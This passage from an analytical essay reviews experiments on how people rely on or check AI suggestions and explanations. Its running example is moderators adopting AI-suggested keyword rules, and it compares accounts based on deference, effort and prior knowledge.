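Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people had predicted well, getting at least 16 of the 20 decisions right. Only 12 of these 23 named the actual rule, the peaks and valleys, while nine described a different pattern and two reported none. With 85% overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them had predicted well.

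These comparisons were exploratory, and a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. The two people who coded the answers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. A moderator could more easily describe a rule about the word "idiot", but her written reason for adopting it would still be poor evidence of whether she had tested it.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted little better than chance. In the group with fully correct highlighting, 59% said they understood. Ratings were related to accuracy only in that second group, and mainly among people who already predicted well.

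Raees and Papangelis also distinguish stated trust from behaviour. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed collected ratings such as trust or confidence, but a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and use it anyway. For behavioural measures, eight experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither count depends on whether the AI was right, so both can mislead in the same way as the adoption rate.

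About half of the experiments used a better pair of measures. Relative AI reliance measures whether people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and relative self-reliance measures whether people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Both require recording the person's answer before they see the advice. To do the same for rules, experimenters could ask a moderator how plausible a rule seems and then see whether looking at comments changes her judgement, although being asked might itself make her more careful.

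### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Baer and colleagues had good reason to ask for predictions, which are easy to score. But Buçinca and colleagues had already found in 2020 that results from prediction tasks may not carry over to real decisions. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

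In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, and the rest were in comparison groups.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
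| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The preferences reversed between the two tasks. Nothing in the results of the prediction task indicated that photographs of similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. The people who made real decisions also trusted the less helpful explanation more. The experiments differed in other ways, including pay, but the researchers repeated both and found the same main results.

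Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but can ignore the explanation when making their own decision. If so, asking moderators to predict which comments a rule will wrongly remove would force them to think about cases, and the experiment would show more testing than occurs on a real forum.

Asking people to think aloud may have the same effect. Of 11 people who described their thoughts while making the food decisions, eight preferred the photographs of similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants analyse the explanations more closely. The group was very small, but the result is a reason to record behaviour without asking people to talk, and to leave questions until the end.

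### An experiment that would measure testing directly

A direct experiment would offer people suggested rules whose precision the researchers already know. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) came close. An algorithm proposed keywords for labelling film reviews as positive or negative, people marked the ones they thought useful, and the researchers knew how accurate each keyword was. For negative reviews, the keywords people accepted most often included "bad", "awful" and "boring", while the most accurate keywords they accepted included "stinker", "unfunny" and, surprisingly, "redeeming". Only "waste" was in the top ten of both lists. Common words may have come up more often, so this difference doesn't show that people chose badly.

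A test of rule adoption should include equal numbers of four kinds of planted rules: plausible and good, plausible but bad, implausible but good, and implausible and bad. A moderator who adopts every plausible rule and no others would then have a discrimination score of 0. If plausible rules were usually good, she would score well without reading any comments. The labels would also need to reflect participants' own standards, which researchers could check by having participants judge a sample of comments at the end.

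The software would hide each matching comment until the participant opened it, and record which ones she opened before deciding. Afterwards she would judge those same comments herself. Her judgments would help show whether she adopted a bad rule without looking or saw that it was often wrong and adopted it anyway. Payment would depend on how the adopted rules performed on new comments.

The researchers would also randomly vary how long participants must wait to check, for example by showing comments at once to some and after five seconds to others. Without random assignment, reading and good choices could be linked because careful people do both. If the delay made people read less and choose worse, that would be much stronger evidence that reading improves their choices.

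Another group would write rules with the same tools but no suggestions. Unlike Lai and colleagues' no-model group, these participants would write the same type of rule as everyone else. Their results would show how often people think of the planted words unaided and how many comments people read before adopting a word of their own. If this group opened six comments per word and people with suggestions opened three, the suggestions would have reduced testing.

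Such an experiment could compare groups but would measure any one person only roughly. If someone reads three comments per rule for ten good and ten bad rules, their score has a standard error of about 0.19, so a person whose true score is 0.5 could easily score 0.3 or 0.7. Averaging over 60 people reduces the standard error to about 0.025, though real differences between people would add to it.

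## The view that people adopt rules because they are suggested

On this view, people check a rule less carefully because an AI system suggested it. A moderator might read some comments before adopting a rule she thought of herself, but adopt the word "idiot" from a suggested list without reading any. Lai and colleagues explained their word-list result this way.

### How a suggestion could displace checking

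The process would start with priming: if the interface shows a moderator "idiot", she will probably consider that word before any other.

Once she has a rule that seems to work, she may stop looking and not think of "moron", or of a narrower rule such as "you idiot". Something similar may have happened to the expert annotators who started from a model's suggestions and added fewer labels of their own.

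The rule's source also makes it more credible. The moderator may assume that an AI system trained on thousands of comments has a good reason to propose a word. If she treats the proposal itself as evidence that the rule works, she will see no need to read comments.

If the first few rules an AI system suggests look fine, a person may decide that the system is good at this and get into the habit of accepting its suggestions. Whether she adopts a rule then depends on what she thinks of the system, and hardly at all on the rule.

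Priming and ending the search early affect which rules people consider, but even a moderator who tests every rule she adopts could be affected by both. The claim that suggestions displace checking therefore depends on credit and habit. If people relied on habit alone, they would adopt good and bad suggestions equally often, and their discrimination score would be 0. Nearly all the evidence on credit and habit comes from experiments in which people accepted or rejected single AI answers.

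### If-then rules as explanations

The experiment most favourable to this view used if-then rules to explain medical advice. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), people without diabetes imagined that they had it. Before each meal, they chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a fictional AI system. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A third group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had.

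The system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were incorrect. For example, it took exercise into account only above 20 minutes, but the correct threshold was 17. The 45 participants first made 18 practice decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then made the 30 decisions that the researchers scored.

People who saw rules (p = 0.049) or past situations (p < 0.001) followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. The people who saw rules had a good chance to test them by comparing the stated thresholds with the results of their practice decisions. They apparently trusted the advice more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

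The evidence for rules is fragile, however. Each group had only about 15 people, and the result for rules depended on excluding one person who had followed just a third of the advice. The researchers had expected that past situations would persuade people more than rules would. The difference was in that direction but was not significant (p = 0.068).

The researchers also counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating good advice from bad. This matters because following more advice can improve decisions. If there are two options and the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, then

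$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two Δ terms are the increases in how often people follow right and wrong advice. When *a* is two thirds and both rates rise by nine percentage points, accuracy rises by three points. An experiment with 15 people per group could easily miss a gain of that size. The extra compliance may therefore have done slightly more good than harm.

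A companion experiment with 45 other people suggests why people might give credit to a rule. Participants who saw rules felt they understood the system better than those who saw no explanation. They were also better at naming the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting what the system would advise in new situations. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the system was practically unrelated to how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007, where 0 means no relation). A moderator who feels she understands a rule may see little reason to test it, although the experiment did not examine whether this feeling makes people follow advice.

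A larger experiment found no such effect of if-then rules. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 crowdworkers to judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third had no AI help, a third saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions along with a rule that Anchors produced for each one. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

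Adding the rules did not significantly change how often people followed the predictions or how often they were right. People also followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they were not acting on habit alone. A defender of this view could reply that a bare prediction already carries the AI's authority, so a rule adds little. If so, the authority comes from the AI's answer and not from the rule.

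Participants' own accounts do not show whether they deferred to the AI. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 16 said they mainly followed the AI, while 80 described using the data and did not mention the AI. Yet people did better when the AI did better, and only 14 of the 200 beat it. This could mean that people followed the AI more than they realised, or that cases that are easy for an AI are also easy for people.

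These participants learned after every decision whether they were right, which may have kept them alert. A moderator does not get this feedback on each comment her rule removes, so a habit of accepting suggestions could last longer.

### Explanations that people barely read

Habit should be easiest to see in people who accept an AI's answer without reading the reasons for it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found signs of this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants used data about university students to predict who would graduate and who would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which data had mattered most to it, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. Each of the 283 people in the analysis made 15 predictions, and the AI was right on 11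 of them.

The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Among participants who received it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making their final choice.

People probably read more than the hidden-instruction result indicates. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed. The researchers later thought they had hidden it too well. Some people may also have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

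The quick participants were not careless either. Before they saw the AI's suggestion, people were right 63% to 67% of the time, whether they took less than two seconds or more than 20. Their final choices were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. People may have taken longer over harder cases, so the difference does not show that thinking longer made them less accurate.

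People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed, and they almost never changed their minds after it agreed. This fits the claim that people stop searching once they have a suggestion, although here the AI was confirming a choice they had already made. The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. A moderator who has thought hard about her own rule may likewise be less likely to replace it with a suggested one.

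When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The table compares these rates for the explanations that took longest to read. The difference between the two rates, in percentage points, corresponds to the discrimination score for rules.

| | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
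| All participants | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 points |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 points |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6 points |

People without AI experience who read text explanations came closest to switching out of habit, since they usually switched whether or not the AI was right. But the researchers described these subgroups without testing the differences between them, so the figures justify a further experiment but are not firm evidence.

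### When following without checking is sensible

One objection is that following an AI system that is usually right can be a good policy. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. Careful reading would have been worthwhile only if it helped people find the AI's mistakes, and the explanations did not help much with that.

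The same can be true of rules. Suppose a moderator sees 15 suggested rules that each remove 100 comments, and no comment matches two rules. As in the earlier examples, good rules have 90% precision, bad ones have 60%, and a wrongful removal does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. Each good rule then has a net benefit equal to 60 correct removals, and each bad rule does equal net harm. The table shows the average net benefit of three policies, without counting the time spent reading.

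| Policy | 12 good rules out of 15 | 6 good rules out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt every suggestion | 540 | −180 |
| Read 3 comments per rule, require all to be right | 486 | 146 |
| Read 10 comments per rule, require 9 to be right | 522 | 240 |

If most suggestions are good, adopting everything beats even the ten-comment test, because the test also rejects some good rules. On the worse list, adopting everything leaves the forum worse off than having no rules. A moderator who learned to trust the system on one forum may therefore do harm if she also adopts everything on another forum, where the model is less accurate. She would have to test at least some of the suggestions to notice the difference.

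The objection therefore weakens the claim that people who skip checking are acting badly, but it doesn't show why they skip it. The adoption rate would be the same whether a moderator copies every rule because she has good reason to think most of them work or because the suggestion stopped her from asking whether they work.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can argue fluently for almost any suggestion, which might lead people to give the suggestion more credit. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Each participant made 20 judgements, either about whether a person had a high income or about whether a school student would pass a class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, made the predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One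 group saw only the predictions. Three others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanation appeared word by word so that people would be less likely to skip it.

People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect. The increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive explanation, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

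The researchers predicted, before collecting data, that stronger persuasion would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. The results did not support this. A plainly worded reason raised compliance, but more forceful language did not raise it further. In an unplanned later analysis, the researchers found that much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. If that finding holds up, people became more willing to follow the AI's wrong suggestions even though the display encouraged them to read its reasons.

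Reading an explanation is also different from checking a suggestion. A moderator could read all of an argument for the "idiot" rule without looking at any comments from her forum.

A field experiment on screening proposals more directly supports the idea that people rely on a written reason instead of checking. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) covers 3,002 decisions by 228 people about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance. The proposals came from a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme for social innovation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons.

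Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in a conference version with the same title, reported that adding written reasons to recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendations alone. People complied more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The researchers suggest that people used the coherence of the text as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right. If so, their habit would be based on how an explanation reads rather than on the AI system's record.

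The extra compliance mainly affected rejections. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that people who saw written reasons rejected substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. She quotes the researchers' 2026 paper as attributing this to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Her article does not give the rates of wrongful rejection or wrongful approval, so the size of the harm is unclear.

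Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, reports that people agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations and 54% of the time in the group that worked without AI. These figures are weaker evidence than figures from the paper itself. The earlier formula gives an estimated acceptance of (0.75 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 46% of the recommendations that people would not have reached on their own. If the two AI groups agreed with GPT-4 about equally often, the written reasons must have changed mainly which recommendations people followed, rather than how many.

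The researchers' accounts of the experiment have also changed. In the conference version, both AI groups made better decisions than people without AI. In the 2026 paper, as Wright describes it, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane 2025), an earlier version, contains evidence against the view. In its mouse-tracking data, people who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's recommendations to fail a proposal on objective criteria overruled them more often, especially when they saw written reasons. People who skimmed the reasons may have accepted them instead of checking the recommendation, while the reasons may have prompted closer readers to check. It is also possible that people who already doubted a recommendation spent longer on it.

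Written reasons may help people who know the subject. Digital Health Insights reports a medical experiment in which a language model's explanations did not significantly improve diagnoses, but physicians who saw them became better at judging when their own answers were right. A moderator who could tell which rules she was unsure about would at least know which ones to test first.

### What would count against this view

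The clearest evidence against this view would be people rejecting bad suggestions once checking becomes easy. Suppose the interface showed ten random matching comments beside each suggested word, so that the moderator could check a rule in a few seconds. If she then rejected most of the bad rules, the effort of searching had kept her from checking before, not the suggestion itself. If she still adopted bad rules, credit or habit would be a better explanation.

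Easier checking would probably also help people with their own rules, so the experiment needs a comparison. Researchers could give everyone the same rules and the same comments, but tell half the participants that an AI system had chosen the rules for this forum and the other half that someone had drawn them at random from a list of common words. If people defer to the AI instead of checking its rules, the first group should open fewer comments and adopt more of the bad rules. None of the experiments on explanations described here varied the supposed source of a suggestion while keeping its content the same.

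The results could also count against only part of the view. People who saw a list of suggested rules might reject the bad ones once checking is easy, yet still think of fewer rules of their own than people who saw no list. Priming would still limit which rules a forum ends up with, even though people tested the ones they adopted.

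## The view that people skip checks that do not pay

A moderator who adopts the "idiot" rule without reading any comments may simply have better uses for her time. On this view, people compare the effort of a check with the trouble it is likely to save them, usually unconsciously, and skip the check when the effort is greater. The fact that a machine suggested the rule matters only if it changes how likely she thinks the rule is to be bad. She would also skip the check on a rule of her own if she trusted it just as much.

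### The condition for checking

A check is worth making when

$$c < q \times d \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *q* the chance that the rule is bad, *d* the chance that the check reveals a bad rule, and *L* the loss she avoids by rejecting it.

The benefit of a check and the effort it takes have to be measured in the same unit, such as the moderator's time. Suppose deleting an insult by hand takes her five seconds, so she values each correct removal at five seconds. As in the earlier examples, she counts a wrongful removal as three times as bad as a correct one is good. A rule with 60% precision that removes 100 comments then does a net harm of 60 correct removals, or 300 seconds. Suppose half of the suggested rules are like this. If she reads three comments per rule and requires all three to be right, she catches 78% of the bad rules. The expected saving is 0.5 × 0.78 × 300,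 or about 118 seconds per rule. Reading three comments takes 30 seconds, so the check is worth doing.

The check is not worth the time if she thinks that only one suggestion in ten is bad, or if the rule would remove only 20 comments. In either case the expected saving is about 24 seconds. For a rule that removes 1,000 comments, even a ten-comment test is worth the time. If people decide this way, they should check common words more carefully than rare ones.

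The condition leaves out the good rules that a short test rejects by mistake. The three-comment test rejects 27% of rules that have 90% precision, and each would have saved her 300 seconds. If half of the suggestions are bad, this lowers the value of the test from 118 seconds to 77, which still justifies running it. If only one in five is bad, as on the better list in the earlier comparison of policies, she does better without the test.

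The condition also treats each rule separately, although she can learn something about the others by checking one. Suppose she thinks a 15-word list is equally likely to contain 12 good words or six. If she checks one word and it is bad, the chance that she has the worse list rises from 50% to 75%. An occasional check can therefore be worth more than the saving on a single rule, and until she makes one, she has to guess *q*.

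### What the moderation bonus rewarded

The bonus in the moderation experiment gave participants little reason to check. Lai and colleagues paid them $0.10 for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and deducted $0.10 for every 100 harmless ones. The bonus could not fall below zero or rise above $2. The calculations below combine these bonus terms with the participants' average pay of $11.80 an hour, and are not in the paper.

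If a rule reports *n* comments that no other rule has reported, with precision *p*, it changes the bonus by

$$\$0.001 \times n \times (2p - 1)$$

Any rule with precision above 50% therefore raised the bonus, unless the participant had already reached the limit. A rule that reported 1,000 new comments with 60% precision added 20 cents, about as much as a participant earned in a minute. A participant who rejected it would have lost that money as well as the time she spent reading.

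A rule with 45% precision would have lost her 10 cents on the same number of comments. Checking a rule by reading three comments took about 30 seconds, which was also worth about 10 cents. Even a check that was sure to expose a bad rule would only have broken even if the rule was certain to be bad. If one word in five made a rule that bad, a perfect check would have saved her 2 cents on average, or six seconds' pay.

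Everyone also had to write ten rules, so a participant who rejected one of her first ten words had to find another. At the word-list group's pace of about 47 seconds per rule, this cost another 15 cents.

The word-list and labels groups also differed in bonus by about as much as the difference in their time was worth. On Reddit, the word-list group's average score was worth about 53 cents less, ignoring the limits on the bonus. Over both sites, the word-list group finished about three minutes sooner, which was worth about 61 cents. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this shows only that working faster could have been a reasonable trade.

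The comparison with the no-model group fits this view less well. On Reddit, Lai and colleagues found that the word-list group earned a lower reward than people who worked without a model (p = 0.018) but took almost exactly as long, so they gave up money without saving time. Deliberately pursuing the bonus can't explain the lower reward either, because adding wide rules with more than 50% precision would have raised it. They must have chosen some words that lost money or missed others that would have earned more.

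However, the no-model group's rules could earn more from the same words. On Reddit, reporting every comment with either of two common insults earned more than reporting only those the model predicted to be toxic. The word-list group's lower reward therefore does not prove that the group chose badly.

### The maze experiments

A test of this view has to deliberately vary how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) does this in five experiments with 731 people, all on single AI answers rather than rules.

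Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

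The table shows how each change affected overreliance.

| Change | Part of the condition | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of small, suggestion only | Higher *c* | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | Lower *c* | Fell in large mazes, no clear change in small or medium ones |
| Written directions instead of highlights | Higher *c* | Rose in medium and large mazes |
| Highlight turned blue after crossing a wall | Lower *c*, higher *d* | Fell to 0% in large mazes |
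| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | Higher *L* | Fell in large mazes |

Highlighting the route saved people a long search in a large maze but little effort in a small one, where they could find the exit themselves about as easily as they could check the route. Written directions were so laborious to follow that they did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation.

In an exploratory experiment, the blue highlight eliminated overreliance, but only 15 people saw it. The result for the bonus is firmer because the researchers registered their prediction in advance and gave each of 114 people both bonuses, one in each half of the task. In the same experiment, making the check easier by highlighting the route apparently did more than raising the bonus fiftyfold, with an estimated effect more than twice as large.

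In the final experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between working with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and working with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. People evidently noticed which explanations saved them work and were willing to give up credits for them.

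Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlights to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but they found no such reduction. They had also expected explanations in large mazes to affect people differently depending on how much they enjoy effortful thinking, since those who enjoy it presumably find checking less of a burden. They found no such difference.

Money also explains only part of what people did. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. With a 50-cent bonus and a one-in-five chance that the AI was wrong, a perfect check was worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds' pay. With a one-cent bonus, it was worth about half a second's pay. The first three experiments offered no bonus, yet people with highlighted routes still caught more mistakes in large mazes than people without them. They must have cared about being right for some other reason. Vasconcelos, in Stanford HAI's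 *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), treats bonuses as a stand-in for other benefits, such as satisfaction. The moderation participants may likewise have wanted to do the job well, in which case a check was worth more to them than the expected bonus.

People can check a highlighted route by following it, and if it leads to a wall, they know it is wrong. They can't learn how often a rule based on the word "idiot" is right just from seeing the word on a list of suggestions. With the list, they don't have to think of the word themselves, but testing the rule takes as much effort as before. If the effort view is right, people should write rules faster with a list but test them no more thoroughly. The moderation results fit this prediction, but they also fit the view that suggestions displace checking.

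Vasconcelos and colleagues name toxicity prediction as a task where their findings may not apply, because it often has no agreed correct answer. A moderator who reads ten comments may still be unsure which ones her rule gets wrong. This uncertainty lowers *d*, and therefore the value of checking.

### When people would rather not know

A check can have drawbacks besides the effort it takes. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers for a private lender in the United States, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed people. In each pair, an AI system gave one borrower less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the prediction before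 they decided. They were choosing whether to examine single AI judgements, not whether to adopt a rule.

In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the predictions and to skip the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

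The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or not white, and participants who learned this were more likely to overrule it. Overruling the AI could cost participants money if they received a repayment bonus. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished. Reading an explanation presumably took the same effort under either scheme, so effort cannot explain the difference. Chan interprets the difference as wilful ignorance.

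A moderator could have a similar reason not to look. If the "idiot" rule clears her queue quickly, reading the comments might show her that it mostly removes jokes between old friends, and she would then feel obliged to give it up. She might therefore avoid checking to keep a convenient rule as well as to save 30 seconds of reading.

This broader idea of cost makes the view harder to test, because if every reluctance counts as a cost, no behaviour could contradict the condition. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the costs and stakes themselves, as in the maze experiments, instead of inferring them from what people choose.

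People can also misjudge what a check is worth. In Chan's second experiment, an AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now knew to distrust the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when they were guided through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

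Similarly, a moderator who knows that some of her members use "idiot" affectionately may feel that she already knows enough, even though this knowledge makes it more useful to check whose comments the rule would remove. She could sincerely weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and still skip a check that was worth doing.

### The effort of applying a rule

Some rules also take effort to use after people adopt them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues studied this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), using a game that had the same structure as noughts and crosses but looked different. Players took turns claiming territories and won by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Some participants saw explanations based on these rules while they practised, and others saw only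 which moves were correct.

The main comparison involved 58 crowdworkers with middling scores at the start, half of whom saw the explanations. The effect depended on the rule:

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. The rule amounted to looking for a winning move, which people could already do.
- For wins in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better (p = 0.028). The rule was to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none.
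- For wins in three moves, people's performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005). They had to make exactly one threat, imagine the position after further moves, and then apply the two-move rule to it.

Ai and colleagues argue that a learned rule helps only if it is simple enough to absorb and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The evidence comes from a narrow task, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

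All the rules were correct, so the experiment concerns the drawbacks of using a good rule, not people's ability to reject a bad one. It still poses a problem for the view that people choose their strategies well. If the three-move rule was more trouble than it was worth, people could have ignored it and played as before. Instead, they did worse, perhaps because they had learned only part of the rule.

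A complicated rule need not be more work for a moderator to run, because software applies it. Complexity makes work more directly for people who learn rules about when to rely on an AI system, since they have to remember the rules and apply them in each case. It can also make work for a moderator who tries to judge a compound rule by figuring out in her head which comments it would remove.

Simplifying a rule's explanation can reduce this work. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from examples with explanations. One group's explanations listed every condition that had led to the classification. Other groups' explanations combined conditions with the same effect, such as "water or mud", left out irrelevant details, or did both. Everyone then classified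 new examples without explanations.

Combining conditions made people more accurate than the full explanation did, whether details were kept (p = 0.009) or removed (p = 0.016). People were significantly faster than with the full explanation only when conditions were combined and details were removed (p = 0.018). The analysis could easily have missed a benefit of removing details alone, because the 99 people were split into very unequal groups and only 15 saw explanations with that change alone. The times measure how quickly people applied what they had learned, not how long they took to read the explanations.

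Participants did not rate the simplified explanations as more useful and were not significantly more confident after seeing them. Unlike the maze participants, they apparently did not notice which explanations saved them effort. If people cannot tell how much work a rule involves, they cannot reliably weigh that work against the benefit. Clearer wording also does not reduce the number of comments the moderator has to read.

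### A sensible choice for whom?

Skipping a check can be sensible for the person who skips it but bad for the people affected by the rule. The moderation bonus gave a wrongful report no more weight than a correct one, which Lai and colleagues describe as a simplification to make the payment easy to understand. Forum members might reasonably consider a wrongful removal three times as bad as a correct removal is good. The table shows what a rule that reports 1,000 new comments would be worth to a participant, and to such a forum if the forum removed every reported comment.

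| Precision | Change in bonus | Net benefit to the forum, in correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −$0.10 | −1,200 |
| 60% | +$0.20 | −600 |
| 70% | +$0.40 | −200 |
| 90% | +$0.80 | +600 |

When a rule's precision is between 50% and 75%, the participant gains from adopting it but the forum is harmed. Checking cannot remove this conflict, because the participant would still earn more by adopting the rule even if they knew its exact precision.

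A volunteer moderator has no such bonus, but she doesn't bear the whole loss either. Suppose the plain "idiot" rule removes 600 insults and 400 innocent comments, and one in twenty of the wrongful removals leads to an appeal that takes her a minute to handle. She spends 20 minutes on appeals but saves 50 minutes of deleting insults by hand. The rule saves her half an hour overall, while her members lose 400 innocent comments.

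A larger penalty would bring the value of checking closer to its cost. If participants lost $0.30 instead of $0.10 for every 100 harmless comments reported, the rule with 60% precision would cost them 60 cents instead of earning them 20. If half of the candidate words had 60% precision and the rest had 90%, the three-comment test would be worth about 15 cents to a participant who already had her ten rules, after allowing for the good rules it rejects. It would cost about 10 cents of her time.

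## The view that people check rules against what they already know

A moderator can adopt the "idiot" rule without reading any comments and still believe that she has checked it. She has read her forum for years and knows how its members use the word, and the rule fits what she knows. If people assess rules this way, a larger penalty or a quicker search would change little, because they don't think a check is missing. But unlike people who defer to the machine, they would reject a suggested rule that made no sense to them.

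Judging whether a rule is plausible takes almost no effort, so this view often predicts the same behaviour as the effort view. Their predictions differ when people can see without any effort how well a rule performs. Someone who skips checks only to save effort should then use that information, while someone who trusts her own knowledge more may disregard it.

### Choosing rules that make sense

The early sessions in *Editable XAI* come close to that situation. Researchers asked 14 university students to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each topic, the students received a learned rule as background and could follow it or write their own. A display showed the accuracy of the rule they were editing. The learned rules were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that followed their own logic. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less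 she used logic. Another followed the learned rule for house prices, but only because its reasoning matched hers.

The sessions are direct evidence of how people assess a suggested rule, because these students were choosing rules rather than accepting single answers. Saving effort is a poor explanation for their choices, since the accuracy figure was already on the screen. But the paper doesn't give a number for "most", nothing depended on how well the rules worked, and the instructions asked for rules that the students agreed with. The students also took cases into account, as most revised their rules several times when they later saw real examples with the correct answers.

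The main experiment involved 43 students, apparently including the same 14. The interface showed an AI's rules as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. One group could only read the flowchart. A second group could write and edit rules, which the software turned into a working model. The third group could also ask the AI to improve their rules by changing cut-off values or rearranging the questions, and accept all or part of its proposals.

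To make the AI and the students disagree, the researchers split each data set into two parts with different distributions, trained the AI on one part and drew the students' background rules from the other. In each of 20 cases per topic, the students predicted what the AI would decide, then saw its decision and the correct answer.

| | Read only | Editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
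| Model's accuracy on the AI's training distribution | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the distribution behind the students' background rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| AI's decisions predicted correctly with the flowchart in view, range over three topics | 62–77% | 88–93% | 88–94% |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

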